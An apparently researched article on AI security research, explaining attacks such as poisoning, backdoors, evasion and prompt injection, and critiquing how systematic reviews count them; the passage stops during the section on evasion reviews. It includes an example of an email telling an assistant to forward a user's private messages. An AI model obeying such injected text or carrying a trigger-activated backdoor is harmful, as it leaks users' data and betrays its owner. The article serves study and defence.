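# What research on AI security studies, and what it leaves out: the evidence from systematic reviews

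## The main attacks on AI systems and how a research field is mapped

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems from people who deliberately attack them. Most research on it is called adversarial machine learning. It studies weaknesses that arise because these systems learn statistical patterns from data. Anyone who can tamper with the data or probe the patterns has a way in that ordinary software does not offer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,354 references on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024. That is too many for anyone to read, so researchers use systematic reviews and mapping studies to get an overview. They collect papers by a fixed procedure, classify them, and count how often each attack and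 defence is studied.

Any such count depends on how the field is defined. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, defines AI security as the part of AI safety that deals with malicious actions against a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that secret information stays secret, integrity means that the system does what its owner built it to do, and availability means that people can use it when they need it.

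AI security is a different subject from using AI for cyber defence. For example, working out how a malware author might fool a detection model is AI security, but training the model to spot malware is not. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, part of a British reference work on cyber security, leave AI for defence to a separate guide. In practice the two subjects overlap, because defensive tools were among the first learning systems that anyone attacked. AI security also excludes accidental failure. Vassilev and colleagues leave out design flaws that make a system inaccurate when no attacker is present. They also leave attacks on the underlying platform, such as breaking into the server that hosts a model, to traditional cybersecurity.

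### A spam filter and its attackers

A company might train its own spam classifier on messages that employees have marked as spam or legitimate. The classifier scores each new message, and every few weeks the company retrains it on the messages employees have marked since.

An attacker who can get messages into a spam filter's training mail can poison it, which means tampering with the training data to damage or steer the resulting model. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case from 2008, in which Nelson and colleagues built spam containing long runs of words that appear in legitimate mail. A filter trained on such messages becomes more likely to mark legitimate mail containing those words as spam. Enough false alarms make the filter useless, which harms availability. Targeted poisoning harms integrity, because the filter keeps working but misclassifies a few chosen messages, such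 as one supplier's invoices.

Cavallaro and De Cristofaro write poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. In slightly simplified notation, let $D$ be the company's own training mail, $P$ the attacker's messages, $T$ the messages on which the attacker wants errors, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $L$ the loss, a number that rises as the model gets more wrong. The attacker solves

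$$\max_{P} \; L(\theta^*, T) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta, D \cup P).$$

The company picks the parameters that best fit all the mail it has, and the attacker chooses $P$ knowing this.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published example, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, and the classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class they had picked. A backdoored spam filter might pass every message that contains some odd phrase but perform normally on all other mail, so routine accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor. This kind of attack harms the system's integrity. The company using the filter may have inherited the backdoor from a model that someone else trained, and researchers have found backdoors that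 persist through further training.

Researchers differ somewhat on how backdoors relate to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoor poisoning as one kind of poisoning. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro also call it a type of poisoning, but then contrast the two, describing poisoning as an attempt to degrade a model and backdoors as an attempt to plant something in it. A reviewer who counts backdoor papers as poisoning papers will report a much larger poisoning literature than one who counts them separately.

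Once the filter is running, the spammer can leave the training data alone and change the message. This is evasion, and the altered message is an adversarial example. Spam filters were early victims here too: in 2004 two groups of researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against the linear classifiers that filters then used. The standard formulation looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that alters the verdict of the classifier $C$:

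$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq C(x),$$

where $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change and $x+\delta$ must still be a valid input. The formula suits pictures, where a small enough change is invisible to a person. It suits email badly. A spammer doesn't care whether the edit is small, only whether the message still makes its pitch and carries its link. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro use the term realisable attacks for those that respect constraints of this sort and produce a working object (a real email, a program that still runs) and not just a point in the model's mathematical space. Evasion harms integrity.

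The remaining attacks on the filter steal information, so they harm confidentiality. In model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs, records the outputs, and builds a copy of the model or recovers some of its parameters. Much of a spam filter's usefulness depends on secrecy, because someone who has learned the model can often evade it. Researchers trained a model to imitate the email security firm Proofpoint's system, then used what they learned to get past the original. Because extraction is often a means to evasion, a paper on it may belong in both categories.

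In an inference attack, the attacker tries to learn about a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker has a particular record, such as an email between a firm and its bankruptcy lawyer, and tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. The clue is the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on examples it has already seen. Property inference reveals facts about the whole training set, such as what share of it has a sensitive attribute, and data reconstruction recovers the records themselves. NIST's taxonomy groups all of these with model extraction under "privacy", and Vassilev and colleagues note that the traditional cybersecurity term is "confidentiality".

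### Language models

Suppose the company now replaces the filter with a large-language-model assistant that reads the inbox, sorts it and drafts replies. The older attacks still apply, and two more become possible.

Prompt injection is text in the model's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. In the indirect form, a third party puts the text somewhere the model will read it. For example, an email could contain an instruction for the assistant to forward its user's private messages to an outside address. Researchers have shown that indirect injections can harm each of the three properties by leaking data, falsifying summaries, or stopping the system from giving useful answers.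 In the direct form, the attacker is the person typing to the model.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. It fits poorly into the older scheme, which classifies attacks by whether they compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, because the system leaks nothing, keeps running, and may do exactly what its user asked. Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal, misuse, to cover it. Kiribuchi and colleagues keep to the three properties and do not use "jailbreak" as a category, because "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" often refer to the same attack, the first describing the result and the second the mechanism.

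### What the attacker knows and can do

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Attacks range from white-box to black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters. Under NIST's stricter definition, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data. Researchers assume this much knowledge mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, which is roughly the position of a spammer with a test account. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example the type of model but not its parameters.

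Black-box attackers differ in how much they can learn from a system's outputs. Some systems return a confidence score, which lets the attacker see whether each edit brings the message closer to the inbox, while others return only the verdict. Either way the attacker needs many tries, and the number allowed is called the query budget. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That many is trivial for a program calling an online service, but a thousand near-identical emails to one company might well attract notice. Attackers can also use few or no queries by crafting the adversarial example on a substitute model and hoping that it transfers to the target.

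An attacker's options depend mostly on what they control, and NIST's taxonomy links each attack to what the attacker must control to carry it out.

| Attack | When it strikes | What the attacker must control | What it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Part of the training data, or the model's parameters | Availability or integrity |
| Backdoor | Training, then use | Part of the training data and the later input | Integrity; in language models also confidentiality |
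| Evasion | Use | The input | Integrity |
| Model extraction | Use | Queries to the model | Confidentiality |
| Inference attack | Use | Queries to the model | Confidentiality |
| Prompt injection | Use | Queries, or a document the model will read | Any of the three |
| Jailbreak | Use | Queries to the model | Restrictions on misuse |

Defences fall into a handful of families:

- Adversarial training puts adversarial examples, correctly labelled, into the training data, so that the model minimises its loss under the worst change an attacker could make: $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$, where $f_\theta$ is the model, $y$ the right label and $S$ the set of changes the defender allows for.
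- Certified defences give a mathematical guarantee up to a stated attack strength; the best-known, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common verdict.
- Detection flags inputs that look unlike the training data and declines to classify them.
- Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training, and robust training limits how far any few examples can pull the model.
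- Model inspection searches a finished model for signs of a backdoor, which the owner can then try to remove by pruning or retraining.
- Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single training record from the output, usually by adding noise during training; it protects the data and gives no guarantee against model extraction.
- Query limits and less detailed outputs make extraction slower and more expensive.
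- For language models, developers train the model to refuse, filter what goes in and comes out, or design the surrounding system on the assumption that injections will sometimes succeed.

A fair test of any of these uses an adaptive attack, one whose designer knows the defence and tries to get round it.

### How a mapping study works

Mapping studies were common in medicine before computer scientists adopted them. *Systematic Mapping Studies in Software Engineering* (Petersen, Feldt and colleagues, 2008) sets out a procedure for mapping software research. For example, a team might use it to map research on attacks against spam filters.

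To map a research field, the team must start with a question it can answer by counting papers, such as which attacks researchers have studied, how that has changed over time, or where the papers appear. Counting papers can't show which attack is most dangerous.

The next step is to write a search string, perhaps `"spam" AND ("adversarial" OR "poisoning" OR "backdoor" OR "evasion")`. Small choices of wording have large effects on the results. This string could miss a paper that says "trojan", a term many researchers use for a backdoor. It will also return papers on using machine learning to stop spammers who evade filters, which is AI for cyber defence. Petersen and colleagues compared the searches behind two maps. The search for a map of object-oriented design required words such as "empirical" or "experimental". They left such words out of the search for their own map, of variability in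 software product lines (families of related programs), because some topics lend themselves to experiments more than others and requiring the words could have skewed the results.

The team then chooses where to search. The object-oriented map drew on all the relevant computer science databases, while Petersen and colleagues searched only journal articles and their subject's main conference and workshop. In AI security, the most important choice is probably whether to include preprints, because a search that excludes them will lag behind current research.

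The team removes duplicates, because a search of several databases will return the same paper more than once, and one piece of work may exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article. Petersen and colleagues do not list this as a separate step, but in the object-oriented map, only the latest paper counted when several reported the same study.

Reviewers then screen titles and abstracts against written criteria and discard papers that do not fit. One useful criterion from the product-line map excluded papers that mentioned the topic only in the opening sentences of the abstract. An AI security map needs something similar because many machine learning papers mention attacks in passing. Screening can remove most of the candidates. Among ten systematic reviews that Petersen and colleagues examined, one went from 5,453 candidate papers to 103, and another from 1,344 to 10. For this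 reason Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen (2022), in *SEGRESS*, a set of reporting guidelines, want reviewers to state when they searched, what period the search covered and how many papers remained after each stage. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether few papers exist or the search was too narrow to find them.

The team then sorts the remaining papers, known as the corpus, into categories. In the procedure of Petersen and colleagues, reviewers collect keywords from the abstracts, group them into categories, and assign papers to these with a short written reason for each, splitting and merging categories as they go. They classify each paper by several criteria at once, including topic and type of research. The types of research include validation (tests in a laboratory) and evaluation (tests in real use). For AI security, the type of research could be more revealing than the topic.

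Disagreements over terms also affect how papers are coded. Kiribuchi and colleagues use a single category, data poisoning, for what NIST's taxonomy splits into five entries. They also complain that the taxonomy lists model poisoning under three identifiers, and that its entries for indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe identical attacks in terms of different goals. Two teams could therefore code the same corpus correctly, each using one of these schemes, and publish different rankings.

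Last, the team counts the papers in each category and draws the map, often as a bubble plot in which the size of a bubble shows how many papers share a topic and a research type. Empty regions are possible gaps in the research. The counts don't reflect quality, so a careful experiment and a sloppy one each add one to the total. Papers can also mislabel themselves. Petersen and colleagues cite a review of web engineering research in which 73% of papers misdescribed their own method, for example by calling something an experiment when it wasn't, and they advise reviewers to read past the abstract whenever the category is in doubt. Results also vary between teams. In *On the Reliability of Mapping Studies in Software Engineering*, Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues compared two published maps of software product line testing and found quite a few differences in which papers the teams included and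 how they classified them. The percentages in a single map are therefore best read as approximate, and a finding that several maps share is more reliable.

### Other kinds of review

A systematic literature review uses much the same search methods as a mapping study, but for a different purpose. According to Petersen, Vakkalanka and Kuzniarz (2015), in *Guidelines for conducting systematic mapping studies in software engineering*, maps structure a research area, while systematic reviews gather and synthesise evidence. A systematic review of spam-filter defences would ask which of them work, judge the quality of each experiment, and perhaps pool the results statistically. It needs a narrower question than a map and far more reading per paper. In practice the distinction is not always clear, and many papers with "systematic review" in the title mostly report counts.

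A rapid evidence assessment is a systematic review done to a deadline, usually for a government or another client with a decision to make. The reviewers take shortcuts, such as searching fewer databases, covering fewer years or using one screener instead of two, and should report which ones they took. These shortcuts make the review more likely to miss relevant evidence.

Security researchers also publish systematization of knowledge papers, or SoKs. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field, has published them since 2010, and according to the site *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge* four other venues have followed, most recently the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024. The organisers' call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, invites SoKs that "evaluate, systematize, and contextualize existing knowledge". An SoK depends on the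 judgement of its authors, who may choose papers for their importance and not because a search string returned them. It is therefore often the better guide to what is true about an attack, but it doesn't reliably show how many people study it. NIST's taxonomy is similar. It draws on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and its authors' own research, and is not presented as exhaustive, so the length of a section doesn't show how much research exists on its topic.

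A bibliometric count uses only publication records: titles, keywords, dates, authors and citations. Because nobody has to read the papers, it can cover tens of thousands of them and show growth over time, but any ambiguity in the keywords carries over into the count. The figure of 11,354 references is roughly this kind of count. It shows how many papers there are, but not how many present attacks, how many present defenses, and how many merely use the word "adversarial".

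## What reviews of the whole field find

Narula, Ghasemigol and colleagues (2025) carried out a mapping study of the whole field in *Exploring research and tools in AI security*. They used 123 selected papers to identify the main research topics and the metrics, tools and standards that shape the research. They write in their abstract that nobody had recently mapped the field comprehensively and that the literature has significant gaps. The abstract contains no figures for particular attacks or defences.

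A corpus of 123 papers is a small sample. Data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University group that tracks scientific publishing, imply that about 33,000 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning appeared from 2019 to 2024. ETO's Research Almanac counts 8,984 with at least one author at a Chinese organisation and puts these at 27% of the total. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of arXiv papers on adversarial examples alone, which reached 13,697 entries. Waseda University hosts a continuation, which uses a classifier trained on his list to find new papers. The continuation gained 2,806 papers between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026.

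Most broad reviews analyse a few hundred papers, and none of the teams described below chose their papers at random. Their results therefore depend heavily on their search terms and on which papers they excluded.

### The Belfast study

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* from Queen's University Belfast. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues did a rapid evidence assessment because their time was limited. They counted only threats from a deliberate attacker to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and left out reliability, bias and the use of AI for cyber defence. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers in English from 2013 through 2023, and used Google to find reports from companies, governments and standards bodies.

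The searches produced about 18,000 publications. The team removed duplicates, kept academic papers only if they came from leading conferences and journals, and discarded irrelevant documents. That left 415 documents, about 2% of the original results: 323 academic papers, 41 documents from standards organisations, 31 industry reports and white papers, and 20 government documents.

The best-known results concern threat models. According to Martinez del Rincon and colleagues, 60% of the papers present white-box attacks and 25% assume that the attacker can easily interfere with training. They call both assumptions unrealistic. They don't make clear whether these are percentages of all 323 academic papers or only of those about attacks. They also don't make clear how many papers make both assumptions, so adding the two figures could count some papers twice.

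"Unrealistic" is also too blunt. White-box attacks are useful as worst-case tests, as the Belfast team accept, but they are much less informative as forecasts of what a criminal will do, and the 60% figure mixes the two uses. How realistic an assumption is also depends on the target. A spammer can't see inside a company's private filter, but someone attacking a product built on a freely downloadable model may well have its parameters. Interfering with training is fairly easy against a spam filter that its owner retrains on incoming mail, and much harder against a model that a company trained once on its own records. The percentages show that researchers often assume an attacker with a lot of knowledge or access, but not how often that assumption is wrong.

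Most of the academic papers deal only with image recognition. The Belfast team attributes this to how easy it is to generate attacks on images. They warn that the results do not carry over to other applications, such as email or software, where the altered input must still work.

They also found no evaluation "in the wild", meaning a test of an attack or defence on a system in real use. The closest were a handful of studies that used realistic testbeds or simulators. Such tests are better described as very rare than as nonexistent, because the same authors, in their discussion of industry, mention an analysis by Meta's AI red team (staff who attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses) and a DeepMind attack on the production version of ChatGPT. The researchers who copied and then evaded Proofpoint's email filter had also worked against a commercial product. Still, if 323 papers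 from the leading venues contain no clear case of a field test, the academic literature provides very little evidence of how attacks and defences perform outside the laboratory.

### A twenty-year survey

*Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards* (2026) covers a longer period, from 2002 to March 2026. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues searched three publishers' libraries (IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and SpringerLink) and Google Scholar. They report finding 437 candidate sources, or 412 after removing duplicates, and their final bibliography has 253 references.

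Readers can learn a good deal from this survey about what the attacks are, but it is a weak measure of how many people study each one. Its search terms include "adversarial attack", a phrase so common that a Google Scholar search for it would return thousands of results, so the 437 must have been chosen from a much larger pool. Tekeste and colleagues describe their method as a combination of manual curation and filtering by a protocol, but their account of the search doesn't explain how they got down to 437. The 253 references also include documents such as NIST's framework for managing AI risk, so the number of research papers is somewhat lower.

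Tekeste and colleagues recorded each paper's threat model, type of attack or defence, kind of data and measure of success. They grouped the attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur. Data poisoning, for example, belongs to data collection, while evasion and jailbreaks appear under both testing and deployment. During testing the attacker may have good access to the model, but after deployment the attacker can usually make only a limited number of queries. This distinction is useful for reading the Belfast figures, because the same attack can be white-box during testing and black-box after deployment. Tekeste and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme mostly reflects image classification and language processing, where research is most active.

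The two teams disagree about when the field began. The Belfast team start in 2013 because, they say, the first academic paper describing adversarial attacks on machine learning appeared then. Tekeste and colleagues call a very similar belief, that the field started in 2014, a widespread misconception. They trace the field to work on spam filters in the mid-2000s and point to a 2007 workshop where machine learning and computer security researchers discussed attacks on learning systems. Few papers appeared before 2013, so the later start barely changes the totals, but it excludes some of the research with the most realistic attackers. Spam research dealt with a real adversary who had an obvious motive, unlike much of the later research on imperceptible changes to photographs.

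### Counts by attack class

The most detailed breakdown by attack class is several years old. He, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems*, studied 245 publications on attacks and the corresponding defences. They searched leading conferences and journals in AI, security and software engineering, then followed citations to find other highly cited work. About 47% of the papers were about evasion, which they call "adversarial attack".

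They then examined a smaller number of attack papers in the other classes: 21 on what they call model inversion, 20 on poisoning and 8 on model extraction. They picked the 20 poisoning papers as representative, so these counts don't show how the remaining 53% of the corpus is divided. The counts are more useful for showing change over time. In half of the poisoning papers, the attack planted a backdoor. This was true of 8 of the 13 papers from 2019, compared with 2 of the 7 earlier ones. He and colleagues thought backdoors had become more common because they are harder to notice than a general loss of accuracy and give the attacker more control.

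He and colleagues use "model inversion" for attacks that other researchers would call inference attacks. They compared 15 of the 21 papers closely. Twelve covered attacks meant to reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, and four covered attacks meant to reveal a statistical fact about the whole dataset. One paper covered both. Thirteen of the 15 used images, so the preference for images extended beyond evasion.

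Fazelnia, Khokhlov and Mirakhorli (2022) covered a broader range of work in *Attacks, Defenses, and Tools* but reported fewer figures. They searched the IEEE and ACM libraries for peer-reviewed papers from 2000 to 2020 and found about 14,500. Two experts cut these to 2,500 by reading the titles, and the team then screened abstracts and followed references to other work. They drafted their classification from a random tenth of the papers. They wanted to create a reference tool for software designers. They don't report the final number of papers or how many fell into each class.

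DSIT also commissioned *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a review by Manchester Metropolitan University and the accountancy and consulting firm Grant Thornton. It covers 72 risk assessments and 28 publications from government and industry, and counts them by the stage of an AI system's life that they address, not by attack.

| Review | Dates covered | Size | Results by attack |
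|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Published 2019 | 245 publications | About 47% on evasion; closer study of 21 inference papers, 20 poisoning papers (10 on backdoors) and 8 extraction papers |
| Fazelnia and colleagues | 2000–2020 | About 14,500 found; 2,500 left after title screening | Three classes, without counts |
| Martinez del Rincon and colleagues | 2013–2023 | About 18,000 found; 415 kept, of which 323 academic | 60% white-box; 25% assume easy interference with training |
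| DSIT (Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan) | Any date up to February 2024 | 100 publications | Counts by life-cycle stage only |
| Narula and colleagues | Published 2025 | 123 papers | No breakdown in the abstract |
| Tekeste and colleagues | 2002–March 2026 | 437 candidates; 253 references | Attacks arranged by life-cycle stage |

Very little in this table can be compared directly. In these reviews, the claim that evasion dominates AI security research rests mainly on one corpus from 2019. Evasion probably led then, since 47% is a large share among four classes. But that corpus predates almost all research on prompt injection and jailbreaks, so there is no good reason to quote 47% as a description of the field in 2026.

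The definitions differ too. He and colleagues put membership inference under model inversion, while the Belfast team treat the two as separate groups and combine poisoning and backdoors in one. Fazelnia and colleagues' "exploratory attacks" class covers membership inference, property inference and model extraction. He and colleagues use "exploratory" to describe evasion, which Fazelnia and colleagues place in its own class. Researchers also disagree about which property an attack harms. He and colleagues say that evasion violates availability, while NIST's taxonomy classifies it as a violation of integrity.

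These differences are large enough to change a ranking. Among the papers they examined closely, He and colleagues count 21 on inference, 20 on poisoning and 8 on extraction. Fazelnia and colleagues would combine inference and extraction into one exploratory class of 29 papers, well ahead of poisoning. A reviewer who counted backdoors separately would find only 10 poisoning papers and probably conclude that researchers neglect poisoning.

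Even a perfect count of papers would not measure harm. Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Map*, looked at existing surveys and SoKs and concluded that most only classify attacks and defences, without describing the damage each attack could do in the real world. They propose a map that links each attack to its effects on people. For instance, a prompt injection that makes a language model reveal personal information breaches the system's confidentiality and, as a result, someone's privacy. The map is conceptual and doesn't measure how often these attacks and effects occur or how many papers study them.

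### How search terms shape the map

The Belfast team lists about 30 search terms. The attack terms include "poisoning attacks", "backdoor attacks", "membership inference", "model inversion" and "model extraction". The list doesn't include "evasion", "adversarial example", "prompt injection" or "jailbreak".

The review still included evasion papers, since one of the team's categories is "adversarial attacks". The search must have found them through other terms, such as "white-box attacks", "black-box attacks" and "robustness". The study's chart of papers per attack term therefore has bars for poisoning, backdoors and several kinds of inference but none for evasion, which was probably the largest class, so the chart is badly misleading if read as a ranking of attacks.

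The search terms may also have affected the finding about white-box attacks. They included "white-box" and "black-box", so papers that used either term had an extra chance of entering the corpus. Papers that didn't state the attacker's knowledge, or that assumed partial knowledge, had to match some other term. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered the 60% figure, because the search favored both white-box and black-box papers.

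More of the search terms refer to defences than to attacks. About a dozen refer to defences, including "denoising", "distillation" and "homomorphic encryption" (a way of computing on encrypted data). This may have contributed to the team's rough estimate that 71% of the papers are mainly about defences and 29% about attacks. The team also don't state how they combined the terms for the academic search. The list includes words as general as "AI" and "security", so the results depend heavily on the combination, and another team couldn't repeat the search from the list alone.

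Tekeste and colleagues publish the full logic of their search. A paper had to contain at least one of eight phrases, among them "evasion attack", "backdoor attack" and the much broader "adversarial attack". It also had to contain a word from a second group, such as "defense", "benchmark" or "survey". The first group has no term for prompt injection or jailbreaks, although the team last updated their search in March 2026, when both were major subjects. A paper on jailbreaks would match only if its authors also used one of the older phrases. Many do call a jailbreak an adversarial attack, but an author who shows that a malicious email can take over an office assistant has less reason to use that term.

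The survey does discuss prompt injection and jailbreaks, and its taxonomy includes jailbreaks. Tekeste and colleagues presumably added some of these papers by hand or found them through the broader search phrases. That is a fine way to write a survey, but the number of such papers in the bibliography doesn't reflect how many exist. Reviews devoted to language models give some idea of what a search like this can miss. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), last updated in May 2026, draws on 272 papers, more than the survey's entire bibliography, and *LLM in the Middle* (2025) covers 198 works that propose attacks or defences.

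The Belfast team's omission is easier to excuse, since their period ended in 2023, when research on these attacks was new. But they defined security as confidentiality, integrity and availability, and jailbreaks don't fit that definition well, so they might have excluded some jailbreak papers even if their search had found them. Tekeste and colleagues similarly exclude papers on general AI safety or ethics unless they deal with adversarial robustness. It can be hard to tell which side of that rule jailbreak research falls on, so two careful reviewers might easily disagree about whether to include a paper.

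The two reviews DSIT commissioned had cut-off dates only about six weeks apart, but their different search terms led them to different kinds of papers. The Belfast team searched for the technical names of attacks and defences, and found mostly laboratory experiments. The Grant Thornton and Manchester team used general terms, such as "Artificial Intelligence", "Risk" and "Cyber", and found risk assessments. A typical paper on model extraction has no particular reason to mention "cyber" or "risk", so a search for those words could miss it. The second team acknowledged that keyword searching may have led them to overlook relevant work, and they had each group of researchers check the other's sources to reduce the problem.

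Reviewers must also decide which part of each record to search. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) looked for papers containing both "poisoning attack" and "supervised learning". It found thousands when it searched all the information held about each paper, but never more than 12 in a year when it searched only titles and abstracts. Neither result is a sensible estimate of the size of the literature. A search of the full record will pick up many papers that mention poisoning only in passing. A search of titles and abstracts will miss relevant papers, because a paper on poisoning image classifiers, for example, will rarely include the words "supervised learning" in its abstract when readers can take that for granted.

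Broad search terms, on the other hand, bring in irrelevant work. Fazelnia and colleagues used terms that included "neural networks" and "adversarial", and their experts rejected about 12,000 of the 14,500 results based on the titles alone. Some of the rejected papers were probably about generative adversarial networks, a common technique for producing synthetic images that usually has nothing to do with security. The ETO total of about 33,000 may include such papers too, so it is only a rough indication of scale.

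### Venues, languages and delays

The Belfast team kept only academic papers from prominent venues, because they wanted the most rigorous and innovative work. They admit that this may have excluded a substantial body of research. It also tilted the corpus toward research on images, because the venues they name include the computer vision conferences CVPR, ICCV and ECCV but no conference on language.

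The concentration on images is probably real, even if the Belfast venue list exaggerates it, because teams using different methods have reached the same result. Paracha and Arshad (2024), in *A bibliometric study toward quantitative research assessment of security of machine learning*, analysed Scopus records from 2000 to 2023 and found that deep learning and computer vision were the most common domains for adversarial attacks. Images also dominated the inference papers that He and colleagues reviewed, although their search included a leading language conference.

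Reviews are more likely to miss research on other kinds of data. Many companies use tabular data, the rows and columns found in bank records or network logs. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review of attacks on models trained on such data, found 14 papers in AI and machine learning venues. Four came from workshops and the other ten from nine conferences, some prestigious and some minor. None came from an AI or machine learning journal. A review that accepted only journal articles would have missed all 14 papers, and one that accepted only papers from top conferences would have found just a few.

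Filters can also distort the balance between attack and defence papers, because that balance varies widely by topic. Among the SoKs compared in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), one on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, while one on membership inference in language models cites 43 attack papers and 8 defence papers. A venue that favours one of these topics will shift the overall ratio.

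The choice of venues also affects which institutions appear to lead the field. In the Belfast corpus, which is limited to venues that specialists regard highly, the most productive institutions are the University of Illinois with 17 papers, Carnegie Mellon with 15, and the University of California, Tsinghua and Zhejiang with 14 each. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has 9. In ETO's much larger count, the Chinese Academy of Sciences comes first with 545 articles, and nine of the top ten institutions are Chinese and the other is in Singapore. The venue filter probably explains much of this difference, but not all of it, because the two counts cover different periods and Chinese output has grown quickly.

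Tekeste and colleagues list a preference for highly cited papers among their criteria, which has a related effect. In ETO's data, articles average 43.3 citations if they have an author in the United States, 25.9 if they have one in China, and 11.7 if they have one in India. India's annual output grew by 395% between 2019 and 2024, so many of its papers are recent and have had little time to collect citations. A citation filter removes many of these papers whatever their quality. It also favours older attack classes, since a 2017 paper on adversarial examples has had nine years to collect citations and a 2025 paper on prompt injection has had one.

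Both DSIT reviews excluded work in languages other than English. ETO's counts include articles with an English title or abstract but omit those published only in Chinese, as ETO explains in *Key trends in global cybersecurity research*, its analysis of the wider cyber security literature. China contributes more English-language articles on adversarial machine learning than any other country, so the omitted literature could be large. None of these reviews estimates its size or checks whether researchers writing in Chinese concentrate on the same attacks.

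The remaining problem is that peer review and indexing delay a paper's arrival in databases such as Scopus. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that more than 65% of the papers it surveys were on arXiv. A reviewer who accepts only peer-reviewed papers will find much of that work late. The Belfast team warn that their figures for 2023 may be incomplete because of these delays. ETO's Research Almanac has the same limitation, and *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes refreshed data that still ends with research published in 2024.

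A year's delay matters in a review of AI security because the field grows quickly. He et al. found that the number of publications rose by 94% in 2017, 66% in 2018 and 61% in 2019. At those rates, a review that missed 2019 would miss about 46% of the papers published from 2016 through 2019. Reviewers often published soon after their searches. Tekeste et al. updated their search in March 2026 and published in early May, and the Grant Thornton and Manchester review came out about three months after its cut-off. Most of the delay comes earlier, from peer review and indexing, and it most affects coverage of the newest attacks, which for any review completed since 2023 are those on language models.

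## What reviews of single attack classes find

A team that reviews only one class of attack can record details that broad reviews skip, such as which images the researchers used and how many queries an attack needed. Some of these teams also rerun published attacks. Their reviews provide the best evidence on the quality of the experiments, and much of it is unfavorable.

### Evasion

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, reviewed 164 black-box evasion attacks on image classifiers. They searched leading security, machine learning and computer vision conferences from 2014 to 2023, then followed citations to other papers and preprints. They left out white-box attacks, so their corpus should be the more realistic part of the evasion literature.

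Suya and colleagues sorted the attacks by the attacker's access to the target model and to data. Some attackers can't query the target before their one real attempt. Others can, and the target returns only a label, confidence scores for the few most likely labels (top-k scores), or scores for every label. The attacker's data may resemble the target's training data fully, partly or not at all, and there may or may not be enough of it to train a useful model. Suya and colleagues found no attack for 12 of the 24 resulting combinations.

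Some of the empty combinations describe plausible attackers. In eight of the 12, the attacker has plenty of data, but not from the same source as the target's training data. Suya and colleagues think this is perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can download a large collection of images but few people can sample from a company's private training set. They also found only one attack designed for top-k scores, although commercial image services commonly return scores for a limited number of labels.

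The missing results matter more because they are hard to infer from neighbouring ones. The best attacks succeed almost every time within 10,000 queries when they can see scores for every label, while the best attack that sees only a label succeeds about 20% of the time. An attacker who sees the top label and its score should do somewhere in between. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong full-score attack to this setting. It beat the one existing top-k attack but mostly did worse than an attack that ignores scores. The label-only result is therefore a lower bound on the top-k risk, and nobody knows how much more often a good top-k attack would succeed.

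Suya and colleagues also found unfair comparisons. One paper introduced the attack ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogate models (the attacker's own stand-ins for the target) and needs 1,242 queries on average. The paper compared it with the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates and needs 2,317. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first tried adversarial examples made on the surrogates, then ran the Square Attack only on the images for which these failed. The combination needed 117 queries on average and always succeeded, while ODS-RGF succeeded 97.7% of the time. The idea behind the combination was already in print when ODS-RGF appeared. Anyone who used the ODS-RGF paper to set a query limit would have overestimated the number of queries an attacker needs about tenfold.

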